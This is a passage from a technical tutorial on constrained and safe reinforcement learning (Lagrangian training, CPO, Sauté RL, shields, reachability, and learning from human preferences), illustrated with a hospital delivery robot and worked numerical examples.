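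Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who always plays at random, every strategy wins equally often on average. But a player who always chooses rock will lose once the opponent can adjust. The multiplier is like the opponent, and the right policy is the one that would do just as well if the multiplier were chosen again.

### Making the multiplier part of the state

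Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a monitoring task to show that the difficulty arises in ordinary problems. An agent moves between a central region, R0, and two outer regions, R1 and R2. From R0 it can only go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and as much of the rest as possible in R0. In the hospital, R0 could be a charging bay, with R1 and R2 the wards on either side.

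The agent can solve this problem by choosing between its two available actions with equal probability, which makes it spend a third of its time in each region. Suppose the developer instead rewards each step in R0 with 1, each step in R1 with λ₁ and each step in R2 with λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to R0 as often as it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the other two regions. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent maximizes its reward by staying permanently in the region with that weight. If both weights are exactly 1, every step gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including the correct one.

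Their remedy is to treat the multipliers as part of the state. During training, the agent learns how to act for every combination of location and multipliers. During operation, the program keeps changing the multipliers after each block of T₀ steps:

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\Big\{0,\ \lambda_i-\frac{\eta}{T_0}\sum_t\big(r_i(s_t,a_t)-c_i\big)\Big\}.$$

Here rᵢ is 1 while the agent is in region i, cᵢ is the required share of time, and η is a step size. The multiplier λ₁ tracks how far the agent is behind on its required time in R1. If the agent spends too little time there, λ₁ rises until the trained policy sends it to R1, then falls once the agent has made up the time.

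Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability one. The expected average reward is below the optimum by at most an amount proportional to η. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds all the requirements, that rewards are bounded, and that each block gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's averages. In their simulation of the three-region task, the agent at R1 switched between always staying and always leaving. Neither rule solves the task on its own, but switching between them brought the average time in R1 to one third. In a larger simulation with four regions, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

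This guarantee covers each run of the robot as well as the average over runs, but only in the long term. The robot could neglect a ward for a whole shift and make up for it the next day. Such a guarantee is fine for monitoring or tyre wear but useless for the stairwell. The robot must also keep updating the multipliers while it works, because the policy at any one moment may be far from optimal.

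It is even possible to keep the reward function fixed if the state contains the right record. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* adds to the state a running total z of past violations, with any surplus subtracted. Each step then earns

$$\tilde r=r+\Phi(z)-\Phi(z'),$$

where z′ is the new total. The function Φ is zero while z is negative, then curves upwards and finally rises in a straight line. The penalties for successive steps cancel except at the ends, so over a whole run the agent loses only Φ of the final total. A robot far over its budget pays the full price for each further violation, and one with enough surplus pays nothing.

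With high probability, this method's total violation and its shortfall in reward both grow roughly as √T over T steps, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. The theorem applies to finite problems with known reward and cost functions. Sauté RL, the earlier method that aims for almost-sure limits, effectively makes the penalty infinite once the budget runs out.

Under the fixed reward, a robot that has kept well within its budget for a month can use up the whole surplus in one bad day without penalty. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method limits how much surplus an agent can carry forward, because its multipliers cannot fall below zero.

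### The reward hypothesis

Whether penalties can replace constraints is part of a wider dispute over Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, the claim that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Szepesvári concludes from his example that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints. Whether he is right depends on what it means for a reward to express a goal, and researchers have proved results for different meanings.

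In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories, where a history records everything the agent observed and did. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest observation and action can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences change when the same experience comes before each alternative. The result allows the discount factor to vary from step to step.

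A limit on an average violates one of the classical axioms, *independence*. This axiom requires that if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C. Bowling and colleagues give an example with a reward and a second quantity whose average must not be negative:

| Option | Average reward | Average of second quantity | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
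| B | 1 | −1 | no |
| C | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Half A, half C | 0.25 | 0.5 | yes |
| Half B, half C | 0.5 | 0 | yes |

A is better than B because B is not allowed. When each is mixed with C, both mixtures are allowed and the one containing B earns more reward, so the preference reverses. When the budget applies to the average across shifts, clean shifts can offset bad ones, so how good a shift is depends on what might have happened in other shifts.

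This result also excludes rewards that depend on the whole history, because any ranking reproduced by the average of a score must satisfy the classical axioms. It does not exclude a reward whose best policy solves the constrained problem, and state augmentation provides such a reward without reproducing the ranking.

An absolute ban on the stairwell conflicts with a different classical axiom, *continuity*. If ten deliveries are better than nine, and nine are better than a fall, continuity requires some gamble between ten deliveries and a fall that is exactly as good as nine. A developer who accepts no chance of a fall rejects every such gamble, but any finite penalty makes some such gamble acceptable, like the 1 in 2,000 risk in the earlier example.

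Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask whether a single reward can rank all policies correctly. They prove that if any reward on the same states and actions reproduces a ranking based on several objectives, then some weighted sum of those objectives does too. Their version of a constrained problem ranks policies that miss a threshold by how close they come to it, and policies that reach it by the main reward. No single reward reproduces this ranking, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

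Requiring a reward to reproduce the full order of policies is a demanding test. Skalse and Abate accept that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. They consider the full order more informative because training on a complex task rarely finds the optimum, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. That seems a fair reason for caution about penalties, although a developer who can verify the finished policy may not care how the reward ranks the ones she discarded.

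*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) compares goals and rewards only by their best policies. It studies goals that are convex functions of the occupancy measure, including constrained problems, and proves that for some of these goals no fixed reward has exactly the same set of best policies. Its example is an agent that should spread its time as evenly as possible. Every fixed reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, but this goal may have none.

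The title of their paper is still defensible, because the reward may change during training. One algorithm repeatedly sets a new reward, another finds a good policy for it, and the average of the resulting occupancy measures approaches the solution. With suitable algorithms, the error after K rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Szepesvári's agent could achieve the average by never crossing in two episodes out of three and always crossing when it starts on the left in the third. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find both policies, but the rule that changes the reward still needs the budget as an input.

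## How do learning algorithms enforce constraints?

Algorithms that change the reward during training most often raise the penalty while the robot is over budget and lower it while the robot is under budget. A developer can also limit how much the policy changes at each update, add the remaining budget to the state, override dangerous actions while the robot runs, or learn which states make a violation unavoidable. These methods differ mainly in when they protect the robot, since some guarantees cover only the finished policy and others hold from the first step of training.

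### Adjusting the penalty during training

*Lagrangian training* alternates between two updates. The program first improves the policy under the penalised reward r − λc, where c is the cost of the step. It then measures the policy's expected cost and changes the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\}.$$

Here η is a step size. The developer no longer has to guess the right penalty, which can be difficult. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated four-legged robot a reward for running in a circle wider than its safe area. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot earned a high reward but accumulated very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

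Suppose the hospital robot's budget is 25 steps in the stairwell zone per shift, and η is 0.01. Each step in the zone gains one delivery, so the robot spends 90 steps there whenever the multiplier is below 1, and none when it is above 1. If the robot retrains fully after each change, the first three iterations are:

| Iteration | Multiplier | Steps in the zone | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
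| 1 | 0 | 90 | 0 + 0.01 × 65 = 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 90 | 0.65 + 0.01 × 65 = 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 − 0.01 × 25 = 1.05 |

The fourth iteration lowers the multiplier to 0.80, the robot goes back into the zone, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The average cost over many iterations approaches 25, but each policy costs either 0 or 90. A developer who stops training at a random iteration therefore has about a 28 percent chance of keeping a policy that exceeds the budget. A smaller step size doesn't help much. With η at 0.001, the robot is over budget for the first 16 iterations, and then the cycle begins.

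Real policies change gradually, which adds a delay. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it keeps rising while the robot is over budget, even if the cost is falling quickly. By the time the cost reaches 25, the penalty is too large and the robot becomes overcautious. Zhang and colleagues regard this lag as the root cause of the oscillation. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) describe the other half of the cycle, in which the multiplier falls once the policy is within budget, and optimizing for reward then pushes the policy over budget again. They suspect that unreliable value estimates also contribute, because the robot gathers much of its data outside the safe region or near its edge.

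Under Lagrangian training, the running robot stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Achiam and colleagues also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000 with a simpler agent. This kept the agent within its limit but could substantially reduce the reward.

Researchers have tried to dampen the swings. One method uses a controller to adjust the multiplier in response to the current violation and its rate of change, as well as the running sum. According to Zhang and colleagues, this adds settings to tune, has no theoretical guarantee and often does no better than the plain update. Liu and colleagues instead sample small changes to each of the policy's proposed actions during training. If a changed action has a lower predicted violation, they train the policy towards it. They report far fewer violations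 and smaller swings in cost on several Safety Gymnasium tasks, although the method depends on a learned estimate of future cost.

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) states the usual view that Lagrangian training ensures safety once the policy has converged but not before. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues showed that the policy may not converge to a solution at all, so even this guarantee is conditional. The developer therefore gets a candidate policy and still has to measure whether it satisfies the constraints.

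### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier applies the same penalty rate in every state. Zhang and colleagues argue that, for a state-wise constraint, this tends to make a policy too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones. They therefore use a *multiplier network*, a neural network that takes a state and outputs a multiplier for it.

The network can make the oscillation worse. When it learns a high penalty for the top of the stairs, it may also raise the penalty in the harmless corridor next to them. Once the robot stops going near the stairs, the network trains mostly on other places, and its penalty for the stairs may fall even though they are as dangerous as before.

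Their remedy uses F(s), the discounted number of future violations from state s under the current policy. The program adds a quadratic penalty, ρF(s)²/2, which responds to a violation immediately instead of waiting for the multiplier to rise. It also calculates a target for each state,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\{0,\ \lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\},$$

and fits the network to these targets. If the multiplier is 0.5, ρ is 2 and F is 0.3, the target is 1.1. While violations remain too large, the program raises ρ, up to a fixed maximum. F is never negative, so if the program calculates it exactly, the target never falls below the current multiplier. A state therefore keeps its penalty after the policy becomes safe there, which removes the fall in the multiplier that sends an ordinary Lagrangian policy back over the limit.

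Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the policies is optimal. But they assume that F is a convex function of the policy, so that a mixture of two safe policies is also safe. Suppose a nurse stands in the middle of the corridor. The robot can safely steer left or right, but the average of those two actions is straight ahead, into the nurse. The theorem therefore does not cover one of the most ordinary situations in the hospital. Zhang and colleagues also assume exact optimisation and a perfectly accurate network. Their proof starts from an optimal multiplier, but the stated assumptions do not guarantee that one exists when no policy has any slack. The experiments are more encouraging, as the researchers report better safety and higher return than existing methods, but they measured these results only on particular tasks.

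### Restricting each update

Achiam and colleagues designed *Constrained Policy Optimization*, or CPO, to keep the robot close to its budget throughout training. CPO recalculates the multiplier from scratch at each update, so past violations don't accumulate in it.

The robot first runs its current policy, $\pi_k$, and records what happens. From these records the program estimates the *cost advantage* of each action, $A_C(s,a)$. This is the extra future cost of taking action a once in state s and then following the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. The program estimates a reward advantage in the same way. It then looks for the policy with the highest average reward advantage, subject to

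$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The first condition limits the new policy's predicted cost. If the current discounted cost is 24, the budget is 25 and γ is 0.99, the new policy's average cost advantage must be at most 0.01 per step. The prediction is imperfect because it averages over the states that the old policy visited, and the new policy may visit others. The second condition therefore keeps the new policy inside a *trust region* around the old one. This region is defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart.

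Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong the prediction can be:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here ε is the new policy's largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, in any state. For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the last term is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99}{0.01^2}\approx 1{,}400.$$

With a budget of 25, the theorem guarantees only that the discounted cost is no more than about 1,425. The bound is useless here because even a robot that spends the entire time in the zone, at a cost of 1 per step, has a discounted cost of only 100. The bound is looser still with the settings in the original experiments, where it lets the cost exceed its limit by about 5,600 for each unit of ε, although the limits ranged from 0.1 to 10.

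An ε of 1 may be too pessimistic, because cost advantages average to zero under the old policy, so a small update usually keeps ε small. Suppose no action has a cost advantage above 1, and the policy change in every state stays within δ, the limit on the average change. Then ε is at most 0.14, but the possible excess is still about 200. To guarantee an excess of no more than 2.5 with ε = 1, the developer would have to reduce δ to about 0.00000003, over 300,000 times smaller than the original setting.

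Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that includes the worst-case error in the constraint. It keeps every policy within budget if the first one is, but they don't use it because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1.

The theorem for CPO also assumes exact advantages and an exact solution to each update. The implementation estimates the advantages from samples and uses simpler approximations of the objective and constraints. It shortens any step that fails the estimated constraint, and if no step in the trust region satisfies the constraint, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis, but like CPO's, its bound loosens as the discount factor approaches 1 and ignores estimation error.

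CPO performs much better in experiments than its theorem guarantees. In five simulated tasks, it brought the average cost close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. However, these results are averages over five or ten training runs per task, and most show a more cautious cost that includes the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon. Measured by the true cost, CPO was already close to the limit without training on the cautious version, and training on it removed nearly all of the remaining excess.

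Achiam and colleagues wrote that CPO gives guarantees throughout training, but *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists it among the algorithms that ensure safety only at convergence. Given the size of the bound, the second description seems safer for a developer to rely on.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Sauté RL, mentioned earlier, adds the remaining budget to the state. Call it z, with z = 25 at the start of a shift. In a simplified form, training replaces the ordinary reward with

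$$\tilde r_t=\begin{cases}r_t & \text{if } z_{t+1}\ge 0\\ -n & \text{if } z_{t+1}<0,\end{cases}$$

where n is a large number.

Suppose the stairwell shortcut takes 5 steps. A robot with z = 12 can use it and have 7 left. With z = 3 it would go 2 steps over, so it should take the corridor instead.

If n is infinite and some policy can stay within the budget, the best policy exceeds the budget with probability zero. But any actual program uses a finite n, which is least effective near the end of a shift. The robot cannot regain budget, so after an overrun it receives a penalty of n on every remaining step. In a shift of 1,000 steps, an overrun after 100 steps leads to a total penalty of about 900n, while one on the last step leads to a penalty of only n. If n is 100, the robot will accept almost a 1 percent risk of an overrun on its last step in return for one more delivery.

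The guarantee also applies only to the finished policy. During training, the robot learns what happens when z falls below zero by exceeding its budget, so it should do this part of its training in a simulator. Afterwards, the developer can start the same robot with a smaller budget, such as 10, without retraining it, provided that training covered those values of z.

The extra variable adds little for the stairwell ban. With a budget of zero, z stays at zero until the first violation, so the method effectively applies a large penalty at every step from then on.

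### Overriding actions at run time

A *shield* is a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that fail the check. If the developer knows which states can follow each action, she can compute the viable set in advance. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the robot inside that set. Unlike the previous methods, a shield can protect an untrained policy.

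A *control barrier function* provides a similar check for continuous motion. The developer chooses a function h that is zero or negative in safe states and requires each action to satisfy

$$h(s_{t+1})\le(1-\alpha)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1.$$

With α = 0.1, the robot can use up at most a tenth of its remaining safety margin at each step. If h starts at −1, it can be no higher than −0.9 after one step and −0.81 after two, so it never becomes positive.

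Consider the robot from the earlier braking example, which is now 3 m from a wall, moving at 2 m/s and able to brake at 1 m/s². Let h be its stopping distance minus its distance from the wall:

$$h=\frac{v^2}{2a}-D=2-3=-1.$$

The next value must be −0.9 or less. The policy proposes to continue at 2 m/s for the next 0.1 seconds. That would bring the robot to 2.8 m from the wall, and h would be 2 − 2.8 = −0.8, so the program rejects the action. It then looks for the gentlest braking that passes the check. Braking at 0.5 m/s² reduces the speed to 1.95 m/s and leaves the robot 2.8025 m from the wall, which gives

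$$h=\frac{1.95^2}{2}-2.8025\approx -0.901.$$

This passes, so the robot brakes at half its full strength. It is cautious to require braking this early, because the robot could coast for several more steps and still stop. A larger α would allow the extra coasting.

The guarantee depends heavily on the choice of h. Suppose the developer had used minus the distance to the wall. At 2.1 m and 2 m/s, h would be −2.1, and the check would allow it to rise to at most −1.89 at the next step. Coasting gives −1.9, which passes. But the robot is then 1.9 m from the wall and needs 2 m to stop, so a crash is unavoidable. A suitable h must have an acceptable action available in every state that it classes as safe, and finding one requires knowing how the robot moves.

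That knowledge can also be wrong. On the wet floor, where the robot needs 4 m to stop, a crash is unavoidable at 3 m, although the dry-floor formula still gives h = −1. If the developer knows how large the prediction error can be, she can subtract it from the limit. With a possible error of 0.05 in h, the robot would have to brake at about 0.75 m/s² instead of 0.5. People are harder to allow for than a wall because they move, so a safe margin has to cover the worst movement they might make.

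Shi and colleagues present an algorithm that does not need to know the transition probabilities. Working backwards from the end of the episode, it estimates which states are safe at each step, and it allows an action only if every state that could follow is in the next step's estimated safe set. Among the allowed actions, it favours uncertain ones so that the safe region can grow. They prove that the algorithm avoids violations at every step while the average loss in reward per episode shrinks towards zero.

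Shi and colleagues argue that every such algorithm needs a list of the states that can follow each action. If the list omits a dangerous state, the robot may end up there. If the list wrongly includes a dangerous state after the best action, the robot may never take that action. The theorem also assumes that costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, which is unlikely in a busy ward.

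Like the supervisor in the earlier example, a shield used in training normally has to stay in place afterwards. The method of Liu and colleagues instead changes how the policy trains. It never replaces an action the robot is about to take, so it provides no last check if the policy is wrong.

### Learning the viable set

For a robot with complicated motion, the developer may be unable to write down a suitable h for the barrier condition. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* calculates the viable set from the rule and the robot's motion. It uses the worst future violation under the best possible policy, the value $V_h^*$ that defined the viable set earlier. Li and colleagues use the fact that this value satisfies a one-step recursion when the next state, F(s,a), is fully determined by the present state and action:

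$$Q_h^*(s,a)=\max\{h(s),\,V_h^*(F(s,a))\},\qquad V_h^*(s)=\min_a Q_h^*(s,a).$$

The worst violation from here on is either the present one or the worst one still to come.

A small example shows how a program can learn these values. Let h be −2 in the corridor, −1 on a slope at the top of the stairs, and +1 on the stairs. The robot can stay in the corridor or roll onto the slope. It always slides from the slope onto the stairs, where it remains. The program first sets V equal to h everywhere.

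After one pass, the value of the slope rises to max(−1, 1) = 1, which means failure is unavoidable from there. But that pass used the slope's old value to assess the move from the corridor, so the move still looks safe at max(−2, −1) = −1. Only the second pass raises this to +1. Staying in the corridor keeps its value of −2, so the corridor is viable. The guarantee requires exact values because values that are still improving can make a fatal action look safe, as they did here after the first pass.

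Neural networks usually learn a discounted version, because the repeated update is then certain to converge:

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),V_h(F(s,a))\}.$$

Discounting makes the estimated viable set too large. Suppose the robot is sliding towards the stairs with no way to stop, and h is −1 until it arrives and +1 from then on. The discounted value n steps before arrival is 2γⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.9, this is negative when the robot is seven or more steps away, so the program classifies it as safe although it is certain to fall. With γ = 0.99, the same error occurs at 69 or more steps. The fixed point approaches the true value only as γ approaches 1.

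Li and colleagues use the learned values to train a policy. In a state that looks viable, the policy seeks reward only among actions with $Q_h\le 0$. In a state that does not look viable, it ignores the reward and tries to reduce the worst future violation. They say this biases the policy towards safer states but does not guarantee recovery.

Their policy is a *diffusion policy*, which begins with a random action and refines it in several steps. This is useful when the safe actions fall into separate groups, as when the robot can pass the nurse on either side. The usual policy for continuous control draws actions from a single bell curve. If the curve covers both sides, the most likely action steers the robot into the nurse, and if it covers only one side, the robot may miss the better route. A diffusion policy can represent both groups and leave out the unsafe actions between them.

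With exact values, a policy that starts in the viable set and always chooses an allowed action stays there forever. The learned values are approximate, so Li and colleagues evaluate safety by experiment. In simulated quadrotor and aircraft tasks, their method achieved the best or nearly the best task performance and rarely classed unsafe cases as safe. It also had the lowest cost of the methods they compared on two Safety Gymnasium tasks, though the lowest cost can still be above zero.

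A learned measure of future risk can also guide the policy's updates without a multiplier. Hao and colleagues calculate one direction that increases the return and another that reduces the risk. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the return rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), and the risk falls fastest in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). Following the first direction alone would raise the risk, and following the second alone would lower the return. Their method removes the part of each direction that conflicts with the other, which leaves (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8). It then scales each to length 1 and adds them to get (0.8, 1.6), a direction that improves both return and risk.

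Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, smooth objectives and small enough steps, each such update increases the return and reduces the risk, and that the policy reaches a chosen low level of risk within a bounded number of updates. In practice, the program estimates the gradients from samples. The researchers report low violation rates on four simulated control tasks.

### Exploring safely with an uncertain model

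Developers often have a rough model of the robot, such as a simulator, but do not know exactly how it will behave on a real ward. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* deals with this by testing each policy in many plausible models before the robot runs it.

The algorithm represents the robot's motion with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a measure of uncertainty for every state and action. It draws several possible motion models from it and looks for a policy that meets a slightly tightened cost limit in all of them. If the policy would not produce enough new information, the algorithm requires it to visit less familiar states. The robot then runs the policy for one episode, and the new data narrow the range of plausible models. In the hospital, the first policies might have to be safe on floors with very different grip, and later ones could move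 faster once the robot had measured the grip in each ward.

The proof that the expected cost stays within the budget throughout training needs a known limit on the error of the initial model and at least one policy that is safe with room to spare in every model within that limit. It also needs enough samples for one of them to be close to the truth. If each of the m numbers that describe the robot's state contributes 1.5 to the exponent in the theorem, the required number of samples for 95 percent confidence is about

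$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e^{-1.5m})}.$$

This is about 1,200 for m = 4 and almost 10 million for m = 10. The researchers acknowledge that the number can be large but report that far fewer samples were enough in practice. For more complicated tasks, they replaced the Gaussian process with a set of neural networks, and they also tested the approach on real robots. Those tests support the method, but the proof does not cover runs that use neural networks or fewer samples than the theorem requires.

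### What each guarantee requires

| Method | What the theory guarantees | When | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian training | Expected cost within the budget | Once training has converged | The policy and multiplier converge to a solution; cost estimates are accurate |
| Multiplier network | No violations from the starting states covered | In the limit of training | Return is concave and violations are convex in the policy; optimisation and networks are exact; an optimal multiplier exists |
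| CPO | Expected cost within the budget plus an error term (about 1,400 in the example) | After each update | Advantages and updates are exact; an allowed update exists, as it does from a feasible start |
| Remaining budget (Sauté RL) | Total cost within the budget in every episode, with probability one | For the best policy, after training | The penalty is infinite; some policy can stay within the budget |
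| Shield or barrier function | No violation at any step | From the first training step, while the check is active | Dynamics are known, or their error has a known limit; the start is safe; an allowed action always exists |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | No violation from any viable state | Once the values are exact | Dynamics are deterministic; the robot starts in the viable set and takes only allowed actions |
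| Sampling-based exploration | Expected cost within the budget, with high probability | In every training episode | Model error has a known limit; a safe starting policy exists; there are enough samples |

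## How does a robot learn from preferences about states and actions?

A shield can keep the hospital robot off the stairs, but it needs a function that measures how close the robot is to breaking the rule, and nobody has written such a function for rudeness. The nurses can still recognise a rude encounter, but how well they judge it depends partly on what they are asked to compare.

### What the person compares

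Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, distinguish comparisons of actions, of states and of trajectories.

An *action preference* ranks two actions in the same state. For example, a person might judge whether a robot three metres from a nurse should slow down or steer left. These answers are easy for a program to use, because the best action in every state is already a policy, but they are hard for the person to give. If she judges only the immediate effect, the program cannot weigh a good action now against a bad one later. She has to judge the long-term outcome instead, so she must predict what the robot will do next. Steering left may look considerate but leave the robot stuck behind a parked bed. One remedy in the survey is to let the robot try each action, follow a fixed policy from there, and show the person what happened.

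A *state preference* ranks two situations, such as the robot waiting beside a door and the robot standing in the doorway. Wirth and colleagues consider this slightly less demanding, although the person must still estimate how well things can go from each state. The program also needs a model of which actions lead to which states before it can turn the answers into a policy. If the nurses judge only the present moment, their answers don't determine whether the robot should visit the best spot once or spend the whole shift in the second best.

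A *trajectory preference* ranks two stretches of behaviour. The nurse watches two clips of what the robot did and picks the better one, without having to predict anything. According to Wirth and colleagues, this is arguably the easiest judgement to make and the most widely used. The program must then work out which steps mattered. Trajectory preferences are also the most general form, because an action preference is a comparison of two one-step trajectories from the same state.

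The survey found no algorithm that could handle trajectories with different starting states. When two clips start differently, a nurse might prefer one because the corridor was empty, which has nothing to do with how well the robot drove. However, a method published the same year, which most later work builds on, routinely uses such comparisons.

### From choices to scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran all three steps of the cycle described earlier (acting, comparing and refitting) at the same time. The person saw two clips at a time, each one or two seconds long, and could prefer one, call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the program dropped the pair.

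Let $\hat r(s,a)$ be the reward model's score for a state-action pair, and let $R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$ be the total for a clip σ. The Bradley–Terry model turns two totals into a probability:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)}+e^{R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with a difference in rating giving the chance that one player beats the other. The program then chooses the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimising

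$$L=-\sum\big[\,y\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+(1-y)\log P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\,\big],$$

where y is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if she chose the second, and ½ for a tie.

Suppose the robot gives way to a nurse in clip A and squeezes past her in clip B, and the current scores add up to 3 for A and 1 for B. The model predicts that a judge will choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.88$. The loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13, if the judge chooses A, and about 2.13 if the judge chooses B.

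If the program can change the two totals freely, training raises the total for the judge's choice and lowers the other. When she chooses A, the slope of the loss is −(1 − 0.88) = −0.12 for A's total and +0.12 for B's. One gradient step with a step size of 1 raises A to 3.12 and lowers B to 0.88, and the predicted probability of choosing A rises to 0.90. When she chooses B, the less expected answer, the same step size moves the totals about seven times as far, lowering A to 2.12 and raising B to 1.88, and the probability of choosing A falls to 0.56.

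The slope is the same for the score of every step in a clip, so this update credits each moment of clip A equally, including those before the nurse came into view. Only other comparisons can distinguish the steps that mattered from the rest. Because the reward model is a neural network, the update also changes the scores of similar moments that nobody has judged.

The formula also assumes that the judge almost never picks a much worse clip, but a tired nurse can press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers were random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. Suppose a nurse picks a clip whose total is 10 points lower. In the plain model, the slope of the loss is close to 1, so the mistake strongly affects the scores. With the assumption of random answers, the slope is less than 0.001, so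 the mistake has almost no effect.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs. If people choose A over B 80 percent of the time, and B over C just as often, the odds are 4 to 1 for each pair and multiply to 16 to 1, so the model predicts that they will choose A over C 94 percent of the time. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, cite psychological research in which people's preferences were not transitive. If the nurses on average prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

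Despite these simplifications, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. However, the results with human judges came from a single training run per task, and one of the researchers did the judging on two of the tasks. For a four-legged robot, training on people's choices worked better than training on choices computed from the true reward, apparently because the researchers had asked the judges to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this preference became part of the learned reward.

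Christiano and colleagues also used less than an hour of human judging to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function.

In these simulations, single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons than clips to get the same result, which supports the earlier doubt about judging a robot's manners from a still picture. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Judges needed a while to understand what was going on in a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

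Collecting comparisons repeatedly during training also matters. When all the comparisons came from the start, the policy later reached situations that nobody had judged, and the agents did poorly.

### Reusing old experience

A policy is harder to train when the reward model keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn mainly from fresh experience because these work better when the reward changes, but they need a great deal of experience. Other algorithms store every past step and learn from it many times, but the stored rewards go out of date whenever the program refits the reward model.

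*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by recalculating every stored reward after each change to the reward model. Suppose the hospital robot once squeezed past a trolley and the program stored a reward of 0.4 for that step. After more comparisons, the reward model gives the same step −0.3. Without the recalculation, the policy would still learn from the old 0.4 and might go on squeezing past trolleys.

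In PEBBLE, the agent also explores for a while before anyone judges it, because an untrained robot moves at random and a nurse can hardly tell which of two random movements is more polite. Its reward in this phase is $\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert$, the logarithm of the distance between its present state and the k-th nearest state in its store. Unfamiliar states are far from those in the store, so the agent learns to move around and produces more varied clips. Lee and colleagues report that PEBBLE did better than earlier preference-based methods on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. A hospital would have to run the exploration phase in a simulator, because a reward for unfamiliar states would also lead the robot to dangerous places such as stairs.

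Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, still use PEBBLE to train their policies, but try to avoid collecting new comparisons for each new task. They first collect 100 human comparisons on each of a few related tasks. They train a network to represent the difference between the two clips in a pair in a way that depends as little as possible on the task. For a new task, the program matches unlabelled pairs of clips to labelled pairs with similar differences, copies their labels, and gives less weight to uncertain matches.

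Wang and colleagues trained policies this way in simulation and then ran them on a real robot arm. The arm stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. An earlier transfer method succeeded 2 times and 1 time on the same tasks, though ten attempts per task is a small test. The approach also assumes that people want similar things in both tasks. In the hospital, a preference for smooth movement might well carry over from delivering samples to delivering meals, but comparisons made during the day would not reveal a preference for silence on the night shift.

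### Choosing which clips to show

The nurses' time is limited, so the program should show them the pairs it would learn the most from. Ideally, it would calculate how much each possible answer would improve the robot's eventual behaviour. Lee and colleagues explain that this calculation is intractable because it has to cover every trajectory the updated policy might produce.

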